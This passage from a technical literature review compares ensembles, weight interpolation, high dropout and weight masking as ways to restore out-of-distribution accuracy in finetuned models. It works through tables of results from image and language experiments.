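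|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights of the output layer | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Order of the examples | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Subset of the examples (10% each) | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

Of the three sources of diversity, new starting weights worked best. With the other two, the models agreed on OOD data almost as often as on ID data. Giving each model its own random tenth of the data seems to be a poor way to make the models differ on OOD inputs.

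In this comparison, the members finetuned on different subsets also had less data than the others. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* therefore repeats the SQuAD experiments with every kind of member finetuned on the same share of the data, from 10% to 100%, but gives those results only as plots. It doesn't report the accuracy of the members' combined predictions. Combining predictions could improve accuracy because the members agree less on OOD data, but the gain also depends on which members are right when they disagree.

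When GPT-2 generated its answers instead of marking them in the passage, new starting weights weren't necessary, since any of the three sources of diversity was enough for agreement to follow the accuracy line. This is probably because a model generating text can choose from its whole vocabulary, which leaves more room for the ensemble's members to differ. Current models usually generate their answers too, so the source of diversity may matter less for them.

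Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, finetuned LLaMA-13B on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. They found instead that shuffling the examples contributed more to the ensemble's performance than changing the adapter's starting weights.

LoRA's initialization may explain this. The adapter adds the product of two matrices to the original weights, and one matrix starts at zero, so all members give identical predictions before finetuning, whatever the other matrix contains. But a new output layer gives each member different predictions from the first step. Wang and colleagues also measured ID performance, not OOD agreement, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. They recommend varying both the starting weights and the order.

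### Five models on 90% of the data

Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, came closest to a direct test, though only on in-distribution data. They finetuned BERT-base with different seeds and averaged the outputs of five models. In one version, each model saw a different random 90% of the finetuning data. In another, each model was a copy of BERT with 30% of its weights pruned, using a random penalty to make different copies more likely to lose different weights.

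They reported full results for two tasks. In MRPC, the model predicts whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in STS-B it rates how similar they are.

| Members | MRPC, one model | MRPC, ensemble | STS-B, one model | STS-B, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the data | 83.48 | 84.34 | 88.35 | 89.04 |
| Random 90% each | 82.87 | 84.19 | 88.17 | 88.84 |
| Pruned copies, all the data | 83.53 | 85.05 | 88.49 | 89.35 |

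Finetuning on 90% of the data lowered a single model's MRPC score by 0.6 points. An ensemble of five such models scored 0.7 points higher than a single model finetuned on all the data. On STS-B, the ensemble scored 0.5 points higher.

This is weak evidence that an ensemble can replace data. Each model was trained on 90% of the data, so any two would share about 81% of the full dataset, and together the models probably covered all of it. An ensemble of five models each trained on the full dataset also did slightly better than the one trained on subsets. On four other tasks, including MultiNLI, using different subsets did not improve the ensemble.

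The gain is also small compared with the losses from large cuts in finetuning data. In Bhargava and colleagues' adapter experiment, for example, RoBERTa-large lost 8.1 points on HANS. The tests are too different for an exact comparison, but an ensemble that gains about one point on in-distribution data can't be expected to recover a loss of that size.

Pruned copies gained more from being combined than unpruned ones, because their predictions were more diverse. Without the random penalty, the pruned copies had 99% of their remaining weights in common, yet the ensemble still gained 1.1 points on MRPC, compared with 0.9 for unpruned models. But pruning has to leave each member about as accurate as before. Kobayashi and colleagues couldn't achieve this on the four other tasks, where the weaker members often cancelled out the benefit of greater diversity.

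### Starting from different pretrained models

Ensemble members can differ more if they start from different pretrained models. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, using image classifiers with only 1,000 labelled examples per task. They gave every member the whole dataset because they considered 1,000 examples too few to split.

Their pool included general pretrained models and specialists, most of which had extra training on one part of the pretraining data. For each task, they picked promising pretrained models, finetuned them with several settings, and used 200 of the 1,000 examples to choose an ensemble of up to 15 members. They then finetuned the chosen members again on all 1,000 examples. The table gives average accuracy over 19 tasks, using versions of ResNet, a common image classifier.

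| Model or ensemble | Average ID accuracy |
|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 70.6% |
| Ensemble, different random seeds | 74.9% |
| Ensemble, different hyperparameters | 75.6% |
| Ensemble, different pretrained models | 76.8% |
| Ensemble, different pretrained models and image alterations | 77.6% |
| One much larger ResNet | 76.2% |

These gains are much bigger than the gains for BERT, but not all of them come from averaging. The single ResNet-50 used standard settings, while the ensembles benefited from a choice among up to 60 finetuned models. Comparing the ensembles with each other is fairer, and those that combined different pretrained models did better than those that varied only the hyperparameters.

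For the OOD test, Mustafa and colleagues used much more data. They finetuned on ImageNet, which has over a million images, and tested on several altered or re-collected versions of it. Ensembles of different pretrained models scored 2.2 points higher on average than ensembles of models with different hyperparameters, and did better on all but one of the shifted test sets. They were only slightly better on ordinary ImageNet images, so their effective robustness was probably higher too, although nobody fitted a baseline. The experiment doesn't show whether the advantage holds with 1,000 examples.

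There is evidence that language models in an ensemble make sufficiently different OOD mistakes when their pretraining differs. In *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, agreement between models from the GPT, OPT and Llama 2 families followed the accuracy line without any other attempt to make the models diverse. Their accuracies also fell on a single line, so the models had about the same effective robustness despite being pretrained on different text, and no family would be an obviously better choice for OOD data.

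### Can different shortcuts cancel out?

An ensemble might do well even if none of its members is free of shortcuts. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found that combining two image classifiers often gave the right answer where both had been wrong. (They were studying the practice of averaging a finetuned model's weights with those of its pretrained original.)

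Their explanation is that different shortcuts can point to different wrong answers. Suppose that in the finetuning photos dogs are black and stand on floors, cows have patches and stand on grass, and camels are brown and stand on sand. One model learns to use the animal's shape and the background, while another uses its shape and fur. Both see a brown dog on grass.

| | Score for dog | Score for cow | Score for camel |
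|---|---|---|---|
| Model using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Model using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Averaging the two models' predictions gives the correct answer, "dog", even though each model is wrong on its own, because the models agree only about the shape. A vote would fail because "dog" is neither model's top prediction.

Lin and colleagues analyse this with a simple three-class model in which every feature carries equal weight. Suppose each member has learned two reliable features and three shortcuts, and no two members share a feature. On OOD data, each shortcut has probability $p$ of being scrambled, which makes it point to one of the three classes at random, so it points to a particular wrong class with probability $p/3$.

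For a particular wrong class to beat the correct one outright in a single member, all three shortcuts have to point to it, which happens with probability $(p/3)^3$, or 2.7% when $p = 0.9$. The ensemble has four reliable features and six shortcuts, so at least five of the six shortcuts have to point to that class, which has a probability of 1.1%. Adding more shortcuts can therefore make the ensemble more accurate, provided that the shortcuts fail independently and the members also add reliable features.

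They also tested this on images of handwritten digits, each with 32 coloured patches. The colour of every patch matched the digit perfectly in training but often didn't in the test. They trained two networks that differed only in their starting weights:

| $p$ | First network | Second network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.8 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.9 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

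The ensemble's lead over the better of its two networks shrank from 6.9 points to 2.7 as the shift got stronger. When the images had only one misleading colour instead of 32, both networks learned the same shortcut and combining them helped little.

This way of cancelling errors requires several things:

- There must be at least three classes. With two, any shortcuts that mislead the members all point to the same wrong answer.
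- The members must have learned mostly different shortcuts.
- The members should be similarly accurate. In the theory, a member that has learned no reliable features can make the ensemble worse than its stronger member alone.
- The members should be similarly confident, or the most confident one will dominate the average.

HANS is a bad fit for this method because it has two labels and targets one shortcut. Three-way NLI datasets seem more promising because errors on them may come from many shortcuts, but Lin and colleagues tested the method only on image classifiers.

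### How strong can the shortcut be?

Hidayat's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, varied how easy a shortcut was to learn. The images were handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. In training, each digit had its own set of backgrounds, so a network could identify the digit from the background alone. A shortcut based on a few backgrounds is easier to memorise than one based on many. The OOD test swapped the sets between digits.

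With four backgrounds per digit, a small network trained from scratch scored 37.5% on the OOD test, and an ensemble of eight scored 42.1%. With eight backgrounds, the ensemble raised accuracy from 71.3% to 88.4%. The share of answers that matched the misleading background fell from 26.9% to 16.3%. With 32 or more backgrounds, single networks already scored above 91%, so an ensemble could add little.

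The ensemble helped most when its members were usually right but still made plenty of mistakes, which agrees with the arithmetic for voting. However, these results depend on the training loss, which was squared error for the networks above. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for finetuning language models, a single network got about 38% with eight backgrounds and the ensemble got about 37%. The largest gain with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, with sixteen backgrounds.

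We can't use these results to predict how finetuned language models will behave, because those models start with far more knowledge than a small untrained network. But the results suggest checking how often individual members follow a shortcut before building an ensemble to fix it.

### Better accuracy or better calibration?

An ensemble can be better calibrated than a single finetuned model even if it is no more accurate. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so answers it gives a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. Expected calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy. Finetuned models are often overconfident, and averaging the predictions of several reduces this overconfidence when they disagree.

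Another common measure is negative log-likelihood, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability given to the correct answer. It penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Because $-\log p$ is convex, averaging the members' probabilities can never make this measure worse than the members' average. For example, if two members give the correct answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, their negative log-likelihoods are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The ensemble gives it a probability of 0.5, so its negative log-likelihood is 0.69. An ensemble's accuracy, however, can fall below its members' average, so an improvement in likelihood doesn't show that the ensemble gets more answers right.

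Wang and colleagues found that ensembles of five LoRA adapters were usually more accurate and better calibrated than a single adapter on in-distribution questions. Adding more adapters, up to 20, helped further, but each increase helped less.

For an OOD test, they finetuned on CommonsenseQA and tested on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects. Finetuning made the model forget some of what it needed for MMLU. The ensemble did not fix this, but it improved the likelihood and calibration. They also finetuned on some MMLU subjects and tested on others. They say the ensemble generally improves accuracy and calibration on OOD data, but they show the accuracies only in plots, so the size of any gain is unclear.

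In their ID results on small finetuning sets, a more accurate ensemble could be worse calibrated. After finetuning on 411 science and maths questions, the LoRA ensemble answered 41% of test questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.40. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 81%. An ensemble of models with only the last layer finetuned had a lower calibration error, 0.25, but got only 32% right.

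Combining adapters wasn't enough to stop the negative log-likelihood from rising sharply during finetuning on these small datasets. A very strong weight decay, which pulls one of the adapter's matrices towards zero, prevented this but often lowered accuracy, so it may not suit someone who cares only about correct answers.

### What else could the same computation buy?

An ensemble of five models needs five finetuning runs and five predictions for every input. With LoRA, the ensemble needs little extra storage, since an adapter for LLaMA-13B takes up 30 megabytes and the model itself 25 gigabytes. But the full model still has to run once with each adapter. A fair comparison would be with a single model that uses the same amount of computation, for example a larger one.

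The evidence comes from image models and is mixed. Mustafa and colleagues found that ensembles matched the accuracy of much larger single models with less than a sixth of the computation per prediction. That figure excludes the computation needed to finetune about 60 candidates for each task. In Hidayat's experiments, however, one larger network scored 25 points higher than two smaller ones with about the same total number of parameters on the OOD test with sixteen backgrounds. Mustafa and colleagues finetuned pretrained models and measured ID accuracy, while Hidayat trained small networks from scratch and measured OOD accuracy, so these results can't show how well ensembles of finetuned language models would perform.

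Splitting a fixed set of labelled examples equally among three ensemble members takes about as much finetuning computation in total as training one model on the whole set. But each member is more likely to miss the rare counterexamples.

Suppose 300 finetuning examples are drawn from a larger dataset in which 1% are counterexamples, and a model needs only one counterexample. A single model finetuned on all 300 has a 95% chance of getting at least one. If three ensemble members get 100 examples each, the chance that at least two of them get a counterexample, enough to win a majority vote, is only 70%. In practice a model needs more than one counterexample, which makes small subsets even riskier.

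Giving every member all 300 examples avoids this problem, and members can still differ in their starting weights, data order or pretrained model. But the ensemble still can't learn from counterexamples that the dataset doesn't contain.

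## What other methods recover accuracy on shifted data?

Averaging a finetuned model's weights with those of the pretrained model can recover out-of-distribution accuracy, and sometimes also improves in-distribution accuracy. Two other methods, very high dropout and random masking of weights, approximate an ensemble in a single training run. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, and the few results for language models are less consistent.

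These methods are in addition to three discussed earlier: training the output layer first, using a smaller learning rate, and finetuning with a prompt. All of them are meant to keep more of what the model learned in pretraining.

### Averaging a finetuned model with its original

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, finetuned CLIP on ImageNet and then averaged each weight with its value before finetuning:

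$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{finetuned}}$$

Weight interpolation combines the weights of the pretrained and finetuned models in a proportion set by $\alpha$, where 0 gives the pretrained model and 1 gives the finetuned one. Unlike an ensemble, the result is a single model, so it takes no more compute to run than either of the originals.

The table gives results for a large version of CLIP. The OOD figures are averages over five test sets, including sketches, sculptures and objects photographed from odd angles.

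| Model | ImageNet (ID) | OOD average |
|---|---|---|
| Not finetuned | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Finetuned | 86.2% | 68.6% |
| Finetuned, averaged with $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Only the output layer finetuned | 85.2% | 72.6% |
| Only the output layer finetuned, averaged with $\alpha$ = 0.5 | 83.7% | 75.9% |

Finetuning the whole model lowered OOD accuracy by 4.8 points. The averaged model was more accurate than both of the models used to make it, on ID and OOD data alike. It was 8.3 points more accurate than the finetuned model on OOD data but only 0.6 points more accurate on ID data, so most of the gain was in effective robustness.

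Choosing $\alpha$ does not seem to require OOD data. The value that worked best on the OOD test sets gave 77.4% accuracy, only half a point more than $\alpha = 0.5$, which Wortsman and colleagues recommend when nothing is known about the shift.

Averaging also makes other settings matter less. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their OOD accuracies differed by up to 8 points. Someone with only ID data couldn't have known which to choose. With averaging, even the less robust learning rate gave good accuracy on both ImageNet and the OOD data. Penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights during finetuning, as Utama and colleagues did, worked less well than averaging.

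### Why does averaging the weights work?

Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually gives a useless model, even if both are accurate. A tiny invented network shows why. It has two hidden units and computes

$$f(x) = v_1\max(0, w_1x) + v_2\max(0, w_2x)$$

With $w = (1, -1)$ and $v = (1, -1)$, the output is always $x$. If we swap the two hidden units, the weights become $w = (-1, 1)$ and $v = (-1, 1)$, and the output is still $x$. But averaging the two networks makes every weight zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 for every input.

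A finetuned model doesn't have this problem because its units normally keep the roles they had in pretraining. Suppose finetuning changes the first network's $w$ to $(1.2, -1.2)$, so that it outputs $1.2x$. Averaging these weights with the original ones gives $w = (1.1, -1.1)$ and an output of $1.1x$, halfway between the two networks' outputs.

Large networks are far more complicated, and the models between the two endpoints are not guaranteed to be accurate. In Wortsman and colleagues' experiments, though, accuracy at every $\alpha$ was at least as high as the straight line between the two endpoints' accuracies, both on ImageNet and on all five OOD test sets.

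Averaging the weights of the pretrained and finetuned models can beat both models, probably in part because they make different mistakes and tend to be confident where they are right. Wortsman and colleagues examined this for the case where they finetuned only the output layer, which makes averaging the weights the same as averaging the two models' output scores. The finetuned model was more confident on ImageNet, while the pretrained model was more confident on OOD data. When the two disagreed on OOD data, the averaged model's prediction usually matched the pretrained model's. The exception was ImageNetV2, the test set most like ImageNet.

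The method needs a pretrained model that can already attempt the task, even if it does so poorly. On satellite and wildlife photos, CLIP scored below 30% before finetuning, yet averaging still raised the finetuned model's OOD performance by 3.5 and 6.2 points, respectively.

For language models, this requirement favours finetuning with a prompt, since a new output layer has no pretrained version to average with.

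### Does it work for language models?

In *Understanding Overadaptation in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Hao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested weight interpolation on three open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They finetuned the models on Dolly, a set of instructions and responses that includes summaries, creative writing and questions. They then tested the models on MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers to 80 two-part questions from 1 to 10.

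Before averaging, they finetuned with one of two penalties. One keeps the weights small, and the other keeps them close to their pretrained values.

| Finetuning method | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 5.68 | 6.57 | 6.52 |
| Penalty on large weights | 5.84 | 6.81 | 6.59 |
| Same, then averaged | 5.96 | 7.10 | 6.83 |
| Penalty on changes to the weights | 5.78 | 6.68 | 6.65 |
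| Same, then averaged | 5.85 | 6.84 | 6.89 |

Averaging raised every score, by 0.07 to 0.29 points. Hao and colleagues say it fixes "overadaptation", in which the model fits its finetuning examples so closely that moving it back towards the original model improves it even at the finetuning task. Consistent with this, Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell when they finetuned it for more passes over the data.

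The gains for Llama-3-8B may be partly noise. When Hao and colleagues repeated one of the averaged versions with five seeds, the scores ranged from 5.84 to 6.01, with a standard deviation of 0.06. The lowest score equals the score without averaging. The gains for the other two models are larger, which makes them more convincing if their scores vary by about as much.

They also measured general ability with MMLU and CommonsenseQA. According to their plots for Llama-3-8B, averaged models kept more of this ability at a given MT-Bench score. They give exact figures only for a comparison with LoRA, where the benefit was almost entirely on MT-Bench:

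| Method | MT-Bench | CommonsenseQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5.83 | 73.71 | 65.29 |
| LoRA, then averaged | 5.99 | 73.87 | 65.31 |

MT-Bench measures how well the model follows instructions, and the other two tests measure how much it has forgotten, so none of them measures OOD accuracy in the sense used for NLI. Hao and colleagues also didn't estimate effective robustness.

$\alpha$ was chosen by trying nine values on 600 conversations that GPT-4 had written to resemble MT-Bench. Someone who can't produce examples like those the model will face would have to guess $\alpha$ or choose it using in-distribution data.

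*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) is a closer test of OOD performance, and its results are less encouraging. It studies reward models, which are language models that score answers by how much people would prefer them. The models were trained on a weaker model's judgements on one set of preferences and tested on different preferences. For a Llama model finetuned on the HelpSteer3 dataset, weight interpolation helped somewhat at $\alpha$ = 0.75, but smaller values made the model much worse on both the original and the shifted preferences. The decline was even clearer for a Qwen model on the same data and for Llama on another dataset.

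The value of 0.5 that worked for CLIP would therefore have been a bad choice here. This may be because a pretrained language model has not been trained to score answers, whereas CLIP can classify photos before any finetuning.

Averaging also has mixed results in other kinds of model. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), averaging with $\alpha$ = 0.5 raised one retrieval score on held-out bird photos from 71.6% to 82.3%, with almost no change on the finetuning task. In *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026), a paper on speech recognition, the averaged model got 8.71% of words wrong on an OOD test, which was worse than the better of the two models it combined (7.95%) and better than the other (9.18%).

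### When does averaging reduce error?

Hao and colleagues explain overadaptation as a trade-off between bias and variance. The pretrained model is biased because it lacks information specific to the new task. Finetuning corrects this bias but also fits random errors in the labels, which adds variance.

They analyse a linear model with more parameters than examples. When there is no penalty, their approximation for the error on the finetuning task can be written as

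$$\text{error}(\alpha) \approx U + (1-\alpha)^2 B + \alpha^2 V$$

Here $B$ is the part of the pretrained model's error that finetuning can correct, $V$ is the error from fitting noisy labels, and $U$ comes from aspects of the task that the finetuning examples don't cover. The error is lowest at

$$\alpha = \frac{B}{B+V}$$

which is below 1 whenever the labels are noisy. Suppose $B$ is 4 and $V$ is 1. Leaving $U$ aside, the pretrained model has an error of 4 and the finetuned model has an error of 1. The best $\alpha$ is 0.8, which gives 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8.

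Penalizing changes to the weights during finetuning can also recover accuracy on shifted data. In the theory, averaging improves on a penalty that is too weak, but if the penalty has exactly the right strength, the best $\alpha$ is 1 and averaging doesn't help on the finetuning task. Averaging may be more useful in practice because trying another $\alpha$ takes no new training, while trying another penalty strength means finetuning again.

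The theory relies on several assumptions:

- The model is linear. This approximates a neural network only if finetuning changes its weights very little.
- The pretraining and finetuning tasks have a lot in common, and the finetuning data varies in far fewer ways than the pretraining data.
- Finetuning improves the model on the new task, despite noisy labels.
- The test inputs come from the same distribution as the finetuning inputs or the pretraining inputs.

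The last of these means that the theory predicts ID accuracy and forgetting but doesn't cover a third distribution, such as HANS for a model finetuned on MultiNLI.

Hao and colleagues didn't vary the number of finetuning examples in their language experiments, so any conclusion about scarce data has to come from the formula. The clearest conclusion is that averaging can't make up for missing examples. Removing examples can only increase $U$, the error from the part of the task that the data doesn't cover, and no value of $\alpha$ reduces $U$. Averaging can still reduce the harm from noisy examples.

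The effect of less finetuning data on $V$ is harder to predict. If many examples bear on the same few parameters, fewer examples make the estimates noisier, and the best $\alpha$ moves towards the pretrained model. But if each example mostly affects its own parameters, a smaller set contains fewer label errors to memorise, and $V$ can fall. The theory therefore doesn't support a general rule that models finetuned on less data should stay closer to the original.

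### Imitating an ensemble with very high dropout

Dropout randomly sets some of a network's features to zero at each update. In *Finetuning with Very-large Dropout*, Zhang and Bottou (2024) dropped 90% of the features that feed the output layer, a far higher rate than usual. They multiplied the remaining features by 10 to keep the total about the same on average. After training, the model uses all its features.

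Each update thus trains a different small model on a random tenth of the features, and the finished model works somewhat like an ensemble of them. This should help when several features predict the label equally well. With ordinary training, the model may rely on one of them and ignore the rest, because one is enough to eliminate training errors. If that feature is missing from the OOD data, the model fails. With 90% dropout, any one feature is missing from nine in ten updates, so the model has to learn to use the others as well.

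Zhang and Bottou tested this on four image datasets with about 10,000 to 25,000 examples each. Each dataset has four parts that show the same classes in different ways, such as photos and sketches. They finetuned on three parts and tested on the fourth, repeating this so that each part was the test set once. The table gives the average OOD accuracy for two pretrained models.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ViT-L-16 |
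|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 72.0% | 70.5% |
| Ensemble of checkpoints from one run | 72.9% | 70.5% |
| Ensemble of models from six runs | 72.5% | 70.5% |
| Averaged weights from one run | 72.9% | 70.6% |
| Averaged weights from six runs | 72.3% | 70.4% |
| 90% dropout | 74.0% | 71.4% |

A single training run with dropout did better than every ensemble. Ensembling dropout models raised the ResNet's accuracy only slightly more, to 74.6%. Zhang and Bottou chose the other settings by ID accuracy, so the method doesn't need OOD data. They report its benefit as OOD accuracy and fit no baseline for effective robustness.

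High dropout works only if pretraining has given the model many useful features. With a ResNet-50 that had less varied pretraining, the gain was 0.6 points instead of 2.0. For a network trained from scratch, the best dropout rate was about zero, and rates above 50% made performance worse. A large language model has had much richer pretraining than either ResNet, so high dropout might work well for it, but these experiments cover only images.

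### Imitating an ensemble by masking weights

The second method works on a model's weights instead of its features. An earlier version, Mixout, resets a random selection of weights to their pretrained values at every update and trains the rest. Aminbeidokhti, Medeiros and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling*, developed this into GMixout. It repeats three steps:

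1. Pick about a tenth of the weights at random and train only those for a number of updates, often 100. The others keep their reference values, which are the pretrained weights at first.
2. Average the newly trained weights with the reference weights to get a new reference.
3. Pick another random tenth and start again.

Each random selection acts as a member of an ensemble, and the moving reference combines them. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues explain the design with a formula for the expected OOD error of $M$ averaged models:

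$$\text{error} \approx \text{bias}^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\text{variance} + \frac{M-1}{M}\,\text{covariance}$$

(The full formula has another term, which is small when the models' weights are close together.) The covariance measures how much the members' errors overlap. With ten members, a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.2, the last two terms add up to 0.28. If the covariance is 0.9, they add up to 0.91, which is only slightly below the 1 for a single model.

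Mixout selects a new set of weights at every update, so its members have little time to diverge. GMixout trains each selection for longer. On one image task, this change and a moving reference together raised OOD accuracy from 69.8% to 75.3%. The moving reference without masking gave only 68.3%, so the masking mattered.

They also ran one language experiment, which they call preliminary. They finetuned BERT-base on CivilComments, without labels for which groups the comments mentioned, and measured accuracy on the group of comments where it was lowest.

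| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 63.6% |
| Averaged weights of five finetuned models | 62.5% |
| LoRA | 58.5% |
| Mixout | 67.6% |
| GMixout | 69.0% |

GMixout was 5.4 points more accurate on shifted data than ordinary finetuning, but the older Mixout alone gained 4.0 points. Averaging five finetuned models didn't help, perhaps because they all relied on the same shortcut. These results cover only accuracy, so they don't show whether effective robustness improved. They also come from BERT-base, which is an old and small model.

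Label balance might matter at least as much as the finetuning method here. Dharmasiri and colleagues trained BERT on roughly balanced labels, and it did better than this on the worst group even with a random tenth of the data, though they used a different training procedure.

### What does each method need?

None of these methods strictly requires labelled OOD data, but they differ in other ways.

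| Method | Needs from the pretrained model | Extra training | How to choose its settings | Gain shown in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight interpolation, images | Saved weights and some ability at the task | None | $\alpha$ = 0.5 was close to the best | OOD accuracy and effective robustness |
| Weight interpolation, language | Same | None | Examples similar to the test | Instruction following, with less forgetting |
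| Very high dropout | Rich features | None | ID data | OOD accuracy |
| GMixout | Saved weights | None, but slower updates | ID data | OOD accuracy |

GMixout's updates took 123 milliseconds on a standard image model, compared with 70 milliseconds for ordinary finetuning, but used about a fifth less memory. Interpolation is the easiest method to try because people can apply it after finetuning a model.

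### Do these methods work with little finetuning data?

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested whether methods that improve robustness with full datasets still do so with small ones. They finetuned image classifiers on three datasets:

- ImageNet, with about 1,000, 5,000 or 13,000 images.
- iWildCam, which has photos from wildlife cameras, with about 1,400, 13,000 or 26,000 images. The OOD photos come from cameras in other places.
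- Camelyon, which has images of tissue that may contain a tumour, with 3,000, 15,000 or 30,000 images. The OOD images come from another hospital.

A method counted as a success only if it improved both OOD accuracy and effective robustness over a reference model. Most methods succeeded on small subsets of ImageNet but often failed on the other datasets. For example, training the output layer first and averaging several finetuned models each helped CLIP on the full Camelyon dataset, but neither helped reliably with fewer images.

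Weight interpolation with CLIP was the only method that succeeded on every dataset at every size, but there are two problems with recommending it on that basis.

First, Singh and colleagues used $\alpha$ = 1 on Camelyon, which by the interpolation formula is just the finetuned model, so averaging did not cause the success on this dataset. CLIP guessed almost at random on Camelyon before finetuning, so there was little to gain from mixing the original model back in.

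Second, the reference model wasn't CLIP, so part of each gain could come from CLIP's better pretraining. We can partly correct for this by comparing interpolated CLIP with CLIP finetuned by training the output layer first, using the full-data results. Interpolated CLIP's OOD accuracy was 10.9 points higher on iWildCam but only 2.6 points higher on ImageNet. The two also started with different output layers, so these differences may not come entirely from interpolation.

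Interpolation did badly with a pretrained model that could not attempt the task before finetuning. Singh and colleagues had to average two finetuned versions of that model instead, and on the full iWildCam dataset the averaged model's OOD accuracy was 5.9 points below the reference.

With very little data, it can be better not to finetune at all. CLIP got 57.4% on the ImageNet OOD tests without finetuning, but an average of 27.5% after a new output layer was trained on the small finetuning sets. On iWildCam, where CLIP did poorly before finetuning, the same kind of training raised OOD accuracy from 16.8% to 19.1%. The effect of a small finetuning set therefore depends heavily on how well the model could already do the task.

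There is less evidence on how the other two methods perform with small datasets. Zhang and Bottou's smallest dataset had about 10,000 images. Aminbeidokhti and colleagues tried GMixout with 25 to 200 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and their plots show that it kept a good balance between ID and OOD accuracy across that range. But even their smallest set had 25,000 images, far more than the few hundred examples in many language experiments.

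The closest evidence from language models comes from Utama and colleagues, who penalized changes to the weights during finetuning. This recovered much of the accuracy that RoBERTa-large lost on HANS after finetuning on a small dataset. Weight interpolation could also help in this setting, and it would be easy to test because they finetuned with a prompt.

However, to match the RoBERTa-large that Tu and colleagues finetuned on all of MultiNLI, the averaged model would have to score over 14 points higher on HANS than either of the two models that were averaged.
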